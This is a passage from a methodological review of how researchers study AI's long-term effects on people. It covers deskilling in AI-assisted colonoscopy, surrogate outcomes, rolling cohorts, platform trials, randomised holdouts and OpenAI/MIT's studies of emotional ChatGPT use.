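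A later Norwegian study found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of GI Genius, a similar system from Medtronic. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

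Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss may be temporary. The studies also used different outcomes. The Polish doctors found almost exactly as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which suggests that they were missing less serious growths. A measure that ignores polyps smaller than 5 mm might not detect that.

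Practice also complicates the Norwegian result. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of 17 months after their first set, and learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in detection without AI.

### How a stable measure can lose its meaning

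Even if researchers never change an outcome measure, it can stop distinguishing between participants. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had this problem in a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and half could also use ChatGPT o1. A machine tested for the protein, so success didn't depend on anyone's opinion. But people without AI could mostly complete the task, sometimes with an expert's help, so there was little room for AI to improve the results.

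In a long study, the AI group can reach the ceiling as well. If version 1 users average 18 out of 20 on a test, version 2 can raise the average by at most 2 points, however much better it is. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making tasks harder, for example with a time limit. They also recommend splitting a task into segments that everyone attempts, even people who failed the previous segment. Both changes are best made before the first wave, because making the test harder partway through would make the waves difficult to compare.

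The mix of tasks can change while the measure stays the same. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger patients. If the share of older patients had fallen from 55% to 45%, the detection rate would have dropped by about 2 points with no change in skill:

0.10 × (35.6 − 14.8) ≈ 2.1 points

Adjusting for patients' sex and age group hardly changed Budzyń and colleagues' estimate, so differences in sex and age probably don't explain the fall. They were less able to adjust for why patients were examined, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

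AI can cause such a shift itself. If a company's chatbot starts answering simple questions, its staff are left with the difficult ones, and customers may rate the staff lower even though they work as well as before. If researchers record how difficult each case is, they can compare cases of similar difficulty. Even a simple measure like time can become ambiguous, as METR found when developers ran agents in parallel.

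Another problem with questionnaires is that respondents' standards can change. Someone who used ChatGPT every day in 2023 might have agreed that "I rely on AI too much", since few colleagues did the same. By 2026, the same person may disagree, with the same habits, because daily use now seems normal. If many respondents did this, the average score would fall even though nobody had become less dependent. The question would lack what statisticians call measurement invariance, which requires that people with the same level of dependence tend to give the same answers in every wave.

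A control group doesn't fully solve the problem. Participants who use AI every day will probably come to see heavy use as normal sooner than people without it, so the two groups would judge themselves by different standards. Researchers can instead ask participants about specific behaviour, such as on how many days in the past week they wrote a report without AI.

Researchers can also use an anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented person whom every participant rates. Suppose participants read about Ana, who asks a chatbot before answering any email, and rate her dependence at 6 out of 7 in the first wave but 4 in the last. Their standard has shifted by 2 points, so the researchers can add 2 points to participants' ratings of themselves in the last wave. This works only if people judge Ana and themselves by the same standard.

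### Anchor tasks and linked scores

An anchor task does the same job in a test of performance. Researchers repeat it unchanged in every wave and use it to work out whether the rest of the test has become easier or harder. Suppose a writing test, taken without AI, combines a few anchor tasks with others that the researchers replace between waves. The same people take it twice, with these average scores:

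| | Anchor tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | 60 | 62 |
| Second wave | 66 | 58 |

People gained 6 points on the anchors, but their score on the other tasks, which were replaced between waves, fell from 62 to 58. On the first wave's other tasks, they would presumably have scored 62 + 6 = 68, so the replacements must be 10 points harder. Adding 10 points to second-wave scores on the replacements puts both waves on the same scale, a step known as linking. The calculation assumes that people improved equally on both kinds of task and that a point means the same on each.

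Within one wave, the AI group and the control group take the same test, so researchers can compare their scores without linking. They need linking to compare scores from different waves, or from different studies that share anchors.

An anchor can become unreliable, for example if participants remember it or someone posts the answer online. If participants are allowed to use AI, a new version may also have seen the task in training. An unreliable anchor is easier to spot when there are several. If scores on four anchors rise by about 6 points and on the fifth by 30, the researchers should probably leave the fifth out of the link.

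Researchers can also anchor blind grading by mixing some unlabelled first-wave reports into a later batch. If the same graders gave those reports an average of 5.0 the first time and 4.6 the second, they have become 0.4 points stricter.

Some of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want organisations to build shared libraries of standard tasks, which would spread the cost. Using the same tasks would make trials of different models easier to compare, but the more people who have access to a library, the more likely its tasks are to leak.

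### Surrogate outcomes

The most important outcomes often take the longest to appear. Doctors care about adenoma detection because it helps to prevent cancer, but a cancer may take years to develop, so studies use the detection rate as a surrogate outcome. The Norwegian study used larger polyps as a surrogate for adenomas, which puts its measure a further step away from cancer.

A surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. The American Gastroenterological Association says that patients are better protected from bowel cancer when doctors raise their detection rates through training and education, but that nobody has proved this for increases that come from devices, including AI. One reason for doubt is that AI may find different growths. *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024), a news report from the American College of Physicians,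 describes a meta-analysis of randomised trials which found that AI increased the number of adenomas detected but apparently not the number of advanced growths. A review, *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, notes that nobody has yet confirmed a direct causal link between AI-assisted detection and fewer deaths.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a criterion for a valid surrogate. The surrogate must help to predict the final outcome, and once researchers know its value, knowing which treatment someone received must tell them nothing more about that outcome. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome, the second condition is:

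P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Hours of practice can serve as a surrogate for learning only if AI affects learning entirely through practice time, so that students who practise for the same number of hours learn equally well with and without AI.

The practice scores in the Turkish school fail this test as a surrogate for exam results. Both AI groups scored higher than the control group in practice, but on the exam one group scored worse and the other about the same.

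A single early measure rarely captures the whole effect, so the economist Susan Athey and her colleagues proposed a surrogate index, which combines several. Researchers use older data that include both the early measures and the final outcome to build a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measures. They then apply the formula to everyone in a new trial and compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups. In a Californian job-training experiment, Athey and her colleagues found that employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

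The index is valid only if Prentice's second condition holds for the early measures taken together and the relationship between those measures and the final outcome is the same in the old data and the new trial. A new model version can violate both conditions.

### When the route to the outcome changes

Suppose version 1 of an AI tutor gives hints. It leads students to practise for an extra hour a week, and their end-of-term exam scores rise by 4 points. The researchers conclude that an extra hour of weekly practice predicts a 4-point gain. Version 2 also adds an hour, but it gives full answers, and scores fall by 3 points because students do less of the thinking themselves.

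| | Extra practice | Gain from practice | Effect of full answers | True effect | Predicted from practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 hour | +4 | 0 | 4 points | 4 points |
| Version 2 | 1 hour | +4 | −3 | 1 point | 4 points |

The prediction was wrong because of the second route to the exam result, which doesn't involve practice time. The researchers measured practice time correctly both times, and a larger trial wouldn't have improved the prediction.

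Adding another measure to the index, such as the number of full answers each student received, wouldn't solve this by itself. Version 1 never gave full answers, so its data can't show how much each one reduces learning. The researchers would need data from a tutor that sometimes gave them, or they would have to guess the effect.

To revalidate the surrogate, researchers need to follow some version 2 users and a control group until the end-of-term exam. They would then see a gain of 1 point where the surrogate predicted 4. This check takes as long as the final outcome takes to appear, so repeating it for every release would be wasteful. A version that gives the same hints slightly faster probably doesn't need a new check, but a change from hints to full answers does, because it changes how the tutor affects learning.

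## Rolling cohorts and trials that let the model be replaced

Researchers can check a surrogate on a new version sooner if new participants are already joining the study when it arrives. Digital health researchers developed such designs about a decade before the chatbot trials of 2025 and 2026, because the health apps they tested also kept changing.

### Testing a principle instead of a product

*Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) describes the choices a team has when it discovers a flaw in its app halfway through a trial. The team can leave the flaw in and finish testing a product it knows is poor. It can fix the flaw without telling anyone, which misleads other researchers. Or it can fix the flaw and report the change, but readers will then ask what the trial tested.

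They propose that the trial test a principle, with the app as only one way of putting it into practice. A principle specifies how an app delivers certain ways of changing behaviour, and how using the app leads to an outcome. One of their examples is an app that aims to increase exercise through goal setting, monitoring and feedback. Users might type in what they did in the first version and choose from a list in the next, while a third version might detect movement automatically. A trial using any of these versions would test the same principle. Not every change is an improvement, though. Sensors may miss cycling, and people who no longer record their own exercise may stop noticing how little they do.

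Before the trial starts, the researchers write a principle statement listing the aim, the behavioural strategies and any parts of the technology they want to test. They keep everything in the statement fixed.

| Level | Question it answers | In the exercise app | During the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Why does the app exist? | More exercise | Fixed, and so is the main outcome measure |
| Behavioural strategies | How should it achieve the aim? | Goal setting, monitoring, feedback | Usually fixed |
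| Elements | What does the user get? | An activity log, charts, reminders | Free to change unless the statement names them |
| Characteristics | What form do the elements take? | Typing, a list or a sensor | Free to change unless the statement names them |
| Workflow | When do the elements appear? | Every Monday, or after a missed goal | Free to change unless the statement names it |

A statement that names every detail leaves almost no room to change the app, while one that names no technology is so general that it could also describe a paper diary.

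Next, the team decides what to change. Mohr and colleagues advise writing down in advance how much people should use each part of the app, so the team can compare this with actual use. To limit bias, the people who decide can look at only the app group's data, so they don't know whether the trial is succeeding. They then ask whether the change would alter the principle statement or offer another explanation if the trial succeeded. They should compare the new version with the first one as well as the latest, since several harmless changes can add up to a different treatment.

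A change to the app can also weaken the trial even if the principle being tested stays the same. For example, a leaderboard may motivate some users and discourage others. The average effect might not change, but results would vary more between people, which makes the effect harder to detect. Researchers can sometimes protect the comparison by making the same change in both groups. If they add motivational messages to keep people using the app, they can send similar messages to a control group that uses a different app.

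The team records each change and the reason for it, groups small changes into numbered versions, and publishes the list with the results. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions*, a more recent consensus paper, adds that the protocol should specify how the team will manage updates, and that the report should separate technical updates from changes in content.

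### Analysing a trial of principles

The simplest analysis compares everyone in the app group with everyone in the control group. It averages over the versions, so it estimates the effect of the service as a whole. To find out whether a change helped, the team can compare versions, usually on how much people used the app, because use responds sooner than health does. This comparison has to account for the fact that later recruits may differ from earlier ones.

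Mohr and colleagues also sketch a way to combine a series of small trials, each with a new version and its own control participants. In simplified form, a participant's outcome is:

outcome = μ + Z × β × (version factor) × (use factor) + error

Here μ is the average without the app, and Z is 1 for the app group and 0 for the control group. β represents the principle and is the effect of an ideal version that people use fully. The version factor and the use factor both lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the effect when the version is imperfect or people use it too little. Every trial adds information about the same β.

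The formula doesn't quite do what its description promises. With U for the amount of use, from 0 to 1, the use factor is:

e^(δU) / (1 + e^(δU))

When U is 0, this equals one half, whatever the value of δ, so someone who never opened the app would get half the benefit of ideal use. Mohr and colleagues present their equations as illustrations that would need refining, and this part would be easy to fix. A harder problem is that people aren't randomly assigned to use an app more or less. The heaviest users may be the most motivated, and might have improved without the app.

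### Dropping the weaker versions

Two years earlier, Mohr and different co-authors had proposed a method for organisations that offer many apps, in *Continuous evaluation of evolving behavioral intervention technologies* (2013). A clinic, for example, might assign its patients among several apps for depression, or several versions of one app, and routinely collect their outcomes. The clinic removes any app or version that does worse than the others by a standard set in advance. It can add new ones at any time, so a product's first test and its later monitoring become one process.

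A trial of principles tests whether an approach works better than a control condition, whereas continuous evaluation only has to identify the worst available version. A version can survive because the others are even less useful, and researchers would need a group that uses none of them to detect this.

Frequent checking also raises the risk of a false finding. If two versions are equally good and the clinic tests for a difference ten times as data accumulate, each time at the usual 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of wrongly declaring one of them inferior at some point. The clinic therefore needs a stricter standard for each check.

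In other cases, a much looser standard is reasonable. If a team has two designs for a reminder and doesn't know which is better, Mohr and colleagues suggest randomly assigning participants between them and accepting a difference with a p-value below 0.50. If the designs are equally good, choosing either one does no harm, and the looser standard requires far fewer participants. They warn that such a result is enough to choose a reminder within that trial but can't support a general claim.

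### How far researchers have used these methods

There is little sign that either method caught on. *Beyond the Randomized Controlled Trial* (Pham, Wiljer and Cafazzo, 2016) examined 71 trials of health apps registered on ClinicalTrials.gov in the year to November 2015. None of the entries mentioned continuous evaluation, and 57 were for ordinary randomised trials. On average, researchers expected to take 21 months from first recruitment to complete data. The search took place only four months after the paper on trials of principles was published, too soon to judge that method, and register entries may omit how a team will handle updates.

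*A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions*, a later review by Anis, Benzies and colleagues (2025), lists only two sources on continuous evaluation, the article by Pham and colleagues and a workshop report. Neither is a trial that used the method, but the review excluded reports of individual trials and may have missed some. Anis and colleagues recommend a different framework, called IDEAS, and consider the other new methods they reviewed underdeveloped.

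Even Mohr's own team later ran a trial in which it made "no substantive changes" to its apps. In the trial, reported in *Comparison of the Effects of Coaching and Receipt of App Recommendations* (Mohr, 2019), 301 people with depression or anxiety used a set of 12 small apps for eight weeks. The team could keep the apps stable because it ran them, but researchers who study ChatGPT can't stop OpenAI from updating it. The trial had no untreated group because the researchers couldn't have stopped control participants from downloading the apps, which were publicly available in Google's store, and chatbot researchers face the same difficulty.

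Other teams have dealt with changes case by case. During the pandemic, researchers had to move a mindfulness programme for children with epilepsy from in-person sessions to video calls. According to their protocol, *A live-online mindfulness-based intervention for children living with epilepsy and their families*, they treated the online programme as a new treatment, kept the first 12 participants' data separate and drew up a new randomisation list for another 100 people. In contrast, *Adaptation of a digital health intervention for rural adults* reports 20 changes to its intervention, all of which the team judged to have left the essentials intact. The count alone doesn't show whether the team chose its changes carefully or applied a lenient standard.

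### When a new model is still the same treatment

Mohr and colleagues use MyFitnessPal, a diet and exercise app, to distinguish changes that keep an intervention's principle from changes that add a new one. Letting users scan a barcode instead of typing in what they ate made logging easier but kept the principle of goal setting, monitoring and feedback. The app's social network features probably added a new principle, because other people can give advice and hold a user to account. If users then lost more weight, nobody could tell whether monitoring or social support had helped them.

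A health app's developer adds such features one at a time, but a new general-purpose model can bring many new abilities at once, and the researchers choose none of them. For example, a trial might test this principle: a chatbot gives students hints on problems they are trying to solve, in order to improve their exam results. Bastani and colleagues' GPT Tutor worked roughly this way. The next table applies the barcode test to some changes that a successor model might bring.

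| Change in the new model | Same principle? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It makes fewer mistakes in algebra | Probably | Students still get hints, only better ones |
| It can speak as well as write | Probably | The hints arrive in a different form |
| It remembers past sessions and picks exercises to suit | Probably not | Tailored practice could raise marks by itself |
| It gives the full solution if a student insists | No | Students may stop solving the problems |
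| It can do the homework on the student's computer | No | It replaces the practice |

A team with its own chat window can turn off memory and tools and repeat the instruction to give only hints, but it still has to check that the new model follows that instruction. Reviewers who don't know which version produced each conversation could count how often, in a sample, the student received a hint before any solution. If the team had set the minimum at 90%, a successor at 93% would pass, and one at 70% would count as a new treatment.

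This check covers only the part of the treatment described in the principle. The new model might also be friendlier, so students might practise for longer. Mohr and colleagues want researchers to ask whether a change offers another explanation for success, but researchers can't list everything that changed when a provider replaces the whole model. They would need consistent results from several versions to claim that hints help regardless of the model.

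The principle also has to be narrow enough that a new model could fail the check. "Access to a capable assistant" is too broad because it would still apply after every update, including one that turned a tutor into an agent that does the homework. A trial with such a broad principle is better described as a study of the service.

### Four cohorts, three months apart

A rolling cohort is one of a series of participant groups that researchers enrol at intervals and follow for the same length of time. Suppose researchers enrol 200 people each in January, April, July and October, and randomly give half of each cohort access to a chatbot. Everyone takes the same writing test, without AI, three months and six months after enrolling. The study takes 15 months.

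| Cohort | January | April | July | October | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts | 3 months | 6 months | | | |
| 2 | | Starts | 3 months | 6 months | | |
| 3 | | | Starts | 3 months | 6 months | |
| 4 | | | | Starts | 3 months | 6 months |

In each cell, the researchers subtract the control group's average from the AI group's. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a busy season at work, cancels out.

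To study length of use, the researchers test two cohorts in the same month. In July, the first cohort has had the chatbot for six months and the second for three. The same model is current for both, so neither the date nor the latest release can explain a difference between the two effects. But the first cohort's extra three months were from January to April, with whatever model was available then.

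To study the effect of calendar date, including the arrival of new models, researchers compare two cohorts after the same length of use. The first cohort reaches six months in July and the second in October. Following a single cohort from its third month to its sixth cannot cleanly separate the effect of the date from the effect of length of use, because both change.

Both comparisons assume that the cohorts contain similar people, but those who volunteer in January may be enthusiasts, and those who join in October may have nine more months of experience with AI elsewhere.

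### Why no analysis can separate three steady trends

The effect of the chatbot might depend on when someone enrolled, how long they have used it and the date of the test. But these are not three independent facts about a participant:

date = enrolment date + length of use

Suppose the study produces these effects, in points on the writing test:

| Cohort | Effect after 3 months | Effect after 6 months |
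|---|---|---|
| January | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| April | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| July | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| October | 9.0 | 13.5 |

One explanation is that each month of use adds 1 point and better models add another 0.5 points for each month after the study begins in January. The January cohort's effect after six months would be 6 + 3 = 9 points. The October cohort reaches six months the next April, 15 months after the study began, so its effect would be 6 + 7.5 = 13.5 points.

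Another explanation is that the models have not become more helpful. In that case, each month of use would add 1.5 points, and each month's delay in enrolling would add 0.5 points to the total gain, perhaps because later volunteers learn faster. The January cohort would again gain 9 points after six months. The October cohort enrolled nine months later, so it would gain 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 points.

The two explanations agree on every number in the table but disagree about whether newer models help people more. Enrolling 80,000 people instead of 800 wouldn't settle it. If E is the enrolment date, L the length of use and D the date of the test, all in months, a model with three steady trends is:

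effect = aE + bD + cL

Adding the same number k to a and c and subtracting it from b changes the total by k × (E + L − D), which is always zero, so the data fit both sets of trends equally well. Sociologists and epidemiologists call this the age-period-cohort problem, because a person's age, year of birth and the current year are related in the same way.

Researchers have to make an assumption to get an answer. If they assume that the cohorts are alike, the comparison in July gives 9 − 6 = 3 points for three extra months of use, or 1 point a month, as in the first explanation. If they assume that the date doesn't matter, the January cohort's rise from 4.5 to 9 points gives 1.5 points a month, as in the second. They should say which assumption they made and show how the result changes under the other.

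Sudden changes are easier to study than steady ones. If a new model arrives in August and the effect jumps by 5 points between the July and October tests in every participating cohort, no combination of steady trends can explain it. Researchers must still rule out other events in those months, such as a new search engine feature that held the control group back.

### What randomising the start date can solve

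In the example, the researchers could make the cohorts alike by recruiting all 800 people in January and deciding by lottery whether each person starts in January, April, July or October. The cohorts would then contain the same mix of enthusiasts and sceptics, apart from chance, so the researchers could rule out the explanation that people who volunteer later learn faster.

People can still change between the lottery and their start date. Those assigned to October have nine months to try other chatbots or lose interest in the study. If the keenest people drop out because they don't want to wait, the October cohort will no longer resemble the January one. The researchers should count everyone from the day of the lottery, including those who leave before they start.

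People may also keep the habits they learned on their first model. Someone who started with an error-prone version might check every answer for years, while someone who started with its successor might never learn to. The lottery would measure the effect of starting three months earlier, but that effect would combine the extra practice with the influence of a different first model. To separate the two, the researchers could keep the old version available through the API and randomly assign some of each new cohort to it, so that people starting on the same date would begin with different models.

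Waiting can also help with recruitment. METR's developers were increasingly unwilling to give up AI for half their tasks, and some people who would refuse to go without a tool permanently might agree to start later. In one such design, the stepped-wedge trial, groups start at different times until everyone has the treatment, and those still waiting serve as the control group. No control participants remain once the last group starts, so the trial can compare six months of use with none only if that group waits at least six months.

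### The cost in precision

Dividing 800 people among four cohorts makes each result less certain. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For two groups of n people each, with a 5% significance level, the smallest effect they can plan to detect, in standard deviations, is approximately:

2.8 × √(2/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. The formula matches the trial by Mohr, who planned for 135 people in each group and expected to detect a difference of 0.34 in clinical outcomes. The next table applies the formula to the rolling design and converts the results into points on a writing test with a standard deviation of 15.

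| Question | People compared | Smallest detectable effect | On the writing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot have an effect overall? | 400 with AI, 400 without | 0.20 | 3.0 points |
| Does it have an effect in one cohort? | 100 with AI, 100 without | 0.40 | 5.9 points |
| Does the effect differ between two cohorts? | 100 with AI and 100 without in each | 0.56 | 8.4 points |

The last row is the largest because the researchers subtract one uncertain effect from another, which multiplies the uncertainty by √2. It is also the row that matters for learning whether a new model changed the effect. If a new version doubled the effect from 3 to 6 points, the researchers would have only about a one in six chance of finding a statistically significant difference between cohorts using the old and new versions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20, each cohort would need about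 1,570 people instead of 200.

Using all four cohorts hardly helps. If the effect rises in a straight line from the first cohort to the fourth, the smallest total rise the researchers can plan to detect falls from 0.56 to 0.53. A writing test before the study starts would help more. If its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, adjusting for them reduces every figure in the table by about 29%, so 0.56 becomes 0.40. Dropout raises the figures again.

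A rolling trial of 800 people can therefore show whether access to a changing chatbot has a moderate effect, but not whether each release made a moderate difference. A team that reports "no significant difference between cohorts" should also give the confidence interval, which will often include differences as large as the effect of access.

### Platform trials in medicine

In a rolling design, every cohort needs control participants. Medical researchers testing several treatments can use control participants more efficiently in a platform trial, which keeps one protocol and one control group running while treatments enter and leave. Jacob, Uvarova and colleagues examine a smaller, related trial in *Evaluation of a multi-arm multi-stage Bayesian design*. It compares two experimental blood cancer treatments with one control group and can drop either treatment at an interim analysis.

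Researchers need fewer participants if they test two chatbot versions against the same control group. With 200 people in each group, two separate trials need 800 participants, while a single trial with a shared control group needs 600 and estimates each effect just as precisely. The single trial also lets researchers compare the two versions directly.

The best-known platform trial is RECOVERY, which began in March 2020 and tested treatments for people in British hospitals with COVID-19. The trial randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. By June, the researchers had reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. That month they also stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine because it had shown no benefit. In a July journal article, they reported that 22.9% of patients given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with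 25.7% of those given usual care alone. They later added other treatments, including aspirin in November, without setting up a new trial.

Dexamethasone soon became part of usual care in Britain, so most patients in the aspirin comparison also received it. The researchers compared aspirin patients with concurrent controls, people enrolled and followed over the same dates as the aspirin patients. If they had used control patients from the spring instead, they would have credited aspirin with saving lives that dexamethasone saved. The US National Library of Medicine also lists contemporaneous control groups, rather than historical ones, among the features of stronger studies.

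### The bias from earlier controls

Researchers often want to use earlier participants anyway, because they have already paid for the data. Suppose a year-long chatbot trial enrolls 100 new people per group in each half, and version 2 arrives halfway through. The second-half controls do better than the first-half controls because their search engines have started to offer AI answers.

| Group | Average, first half | Average, second half |
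|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 60 | 66 |
| Version 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Version 2 | | 70 |

Version 2 raises scores by 4 points compared with concurrent controls. If the researchers also include the earlier controls, the control average falls to 63 and the effect is overestimated at 7 points. Including them lowers the smallest detectable effect only from 0.40 to 0.34 standard deviations.

Marta Bofill Roig and her colleagues showed in 2022 that a regression model can keep the earlier controls and remove the bias by estimating how scores changed between periods, provided that time affects every group by the same amount. If version 1 users had also improved by 6 points, the model would correctly estimate version 2's effect as 4 points. In the table they didn't improve at all, so the model estimates a common improvement of 3 points, halfway between the two groups, and an effect of 5.5 points for version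 2.

It is risky to assume that outcomes in an AI trial will change equally over time in every group. A better search engine will help the control group more than people who already have a chatbot, while growing experience with AI may help the chatbot group more. The main result should therefore come from concurrent controls, with earlier controls used at most in a secondary analysis.

The same problem arises when researchers improve a product between pilot studies. *Optimizing Feasibility and Acceptability of an Online Expressive Writing Intervention for Survivors* reports that the share of young cancer survivors who followed the programme rose from 25.0% in one cohort to 83.3% in the next. Between cohorts, the team extended the programme from three weeks to six and refined the writing prompts. The rise is so large that the changes probably helped, but nobody in the second cohort used the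 old programme, so some of the rise could come from different people or circumstances. The comparison also can't show which change mattered more.

### Applying these designs to AI models

In a platform trial of chatbots, each model version would be a treatment. Medical researchers decide when to drop a drug, but an AI provider can withdraw a version while people are still using it. Researchers therefore have to stop assigning people to that version early enough for the last participants to finish. If follow-up lasts six months, OpenAI's usual minimum of six months' notice for generally available API models is just long enough for researchers to stop on the day it announces the retirement date. The three months' notice it gave for GPT-4o would have been too short for some participants to finish.

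The AI trials of 2025 and 2026 have used parts of these designs. In his second experiment, Merali compared 13 models with one group that had no AI, as a platform trial would, but he measured performance on short tasks and didn't add or remove models over months of use. METR's pilot randomly assigned people to do a fixed research task with Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, so it compared the new model with an old one at the same time. But it had no group without AI and lasted eight working hours per person.

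METR's second experiment with developers looks most like a rolling design, because it let people use current tools and included both returning and new participants. Both groups took part over the same period, so a general improvement in the tools can't easily explain why their estimated speed-ups differed. But developers weren't randomly assigned to join earlier or later, and the two groups differed in other ways. Comparing the returning developers with their own earlier results involves some of the same people, but both their tools and their experience had changed.

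No published chatbot trial appears to have combined successive cohorts, months of follow-up and random assignment to old and new versions. With 800 people in four cohorts, such a trial could give a third of each cohort the old version, a third the new one and a third no AI. With the cohorts pooled, it could detect a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations between any two groups, provided that the same two versions stayed available for the full 15 months.

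## Panels and experiments inside AI platforms

A platform-embedded panel is a group of users whom researchers follow over time through an AI product, with usage records and often surveys. A year-long comparison of two model versions requires both to stay available. Outside researchers can't guarantee this, but an AI provider can, because it decides which version each user gets and when. The provider also already has users and records of what they do.

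### What a panel needs to record

Suppose a provider invites a random sample of its chatbot's users to join a two-year panel on writing skill. It would need five things.

| Part | What the provider does | What researchers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Explains the study and lets people decline or leave | Permission to link a person's records to their answers |
| Stable identifier | Gives each person a code that survives a new phone or a new subscription | The ability to tell a change in people from a change in who uses the product |
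| Version log | Stores the exact version, settings and date with every exchange | The date on which each person's treatment changed |
| Repeated surveys and tests | Asks the same questions and sets comparable tasks every few months | Everything that usage records don't contain, such as loneliness or unaided skill |
| Outside outcomes | Links exam results or work records, with permission | Evidence that using the product changed anything outside it |

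The version log has to come from the provider's servers, because the name on a user's screen may not identify the model that answered.

Even a panel with all five parts is only descriptive. If members write worse without AI in the months after an update, the cause may be the update or something else that happened in those months, such as the summer holidays. To estimate the effect of the new version, the provider needs to compare these members with people who didn't get it over the same period.

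### Staggered launches and randomised holdouts

In a staggered launch, the provider gives a new version to some users before others. Companies often do this already to catch faults early, and experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using such launches for research. Suppose a provider moves users in region A to version 2 on May 1 and users in region B on August 1. In April and July, panel members in both regions take a writing test without AI.

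| | April | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, version 2 from May | 60 | 67 | +7 |
| Region B, version 1 until August | 55 | 59 | +4 |

A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

(67 − 60) − (59 − 55) = 3 points

Comparing the regions in July alone would give 8 points, but region A was already 5 points ahead in April. Looking only at region A's gain since April would give 7 points, but region B gained 4 over the same period without the new version.

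The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that region A would also have gained 4 points if it had stayed on version 1. If employers in region A started a writing course in May that added 2 points, the true effect of version 2 is 1 point. Researchers can check whether scores in the two regions moved together before the launch, but this check wouldn't reveal a course that began in the same month.

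Researchers should compare people who switch to a new version only with people who haven't switched yet. Suppose region A switches to version 2 before region B, and both regions gain 7 points between July and October. In each region, 4 points would have come anyway and 3 come from version 2, which is still improving people's writing in region A. Using region A as the comparison group for region B would show no effect, although version 2 helped in both.

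A randomised holdout removes the need for parallel trends. The provider uses a lottery to keep some users on the old version while everyone else moves to the new one. Suppose it holds back 10,000 of 200,000 panel members for six months. At 80% power, the smallest effect it can plan to detect, in standard deviations, is:

2.8 × √(1/10,000 + 1/190,000) ≈ 0.03

If only a tenth of each group takes the writing test, the figure rises to about 0.09, still far below the 0.56 for comparing effects between two rolling cohorts of 200 people. With samples this large, the main worry is bias from who takes the test, rather than chance. For example, people annoyed at missing the new version may be less willing to take the test.

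A holdout also disadvantages the users kept on the older version. If version 2 corrects a safety problem, the provider would have to make the same correction in version 1 or end the holdout early. Companies routinely test small product changes without asking each user, but research on emotions is more sensitive. Facebook drew heavy criticism in 2014 after it altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to study their moods without specifically asking them.

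### OpenAI and MIT's paired studies

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined a platform study with a separate trial. It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The platform study compared users who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of this mode on at least one day with a random group of other voice users. A language model labelled more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or affection. Nobody at OpenAI read the conversations, and the study stored only the labels.

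Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 of the heavy users for three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, most used about as much emotional language as before, or less, while a small number used more over time. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives was responsible.

They also received 4,076 survey responses but could compare answers with conversation labels for only about 400 people, partly because they limited the comparison to users who mostly wrote or spoke English. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

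OpenAI and MIT recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. Participants agreed to have their individual data analyzed and used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, practical or the participant's choice).

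In an early sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most of the emotional signs appeared between 3 and 10 times as often in voice as in text. But in the trial, where people didn't choose their mode, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. They suggest that people looking for emotional contact tend to choose voice. OpenAI could easily have mistaken this difference between users for an effect of voice if it had looked only at usage records.

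Participants in the trial ended the month less lonely but socialising less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT. Heavier users reported more dependence, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so heavier use may not have caused it. Phang and colleagues also caution that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes in well-being. Neither study compared successive model versions, so the two are a better example of combining methods than of following people through a model update.

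### 802 developers across three model releases

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, used an employer's records instead of a provider's to follow 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the company's code.

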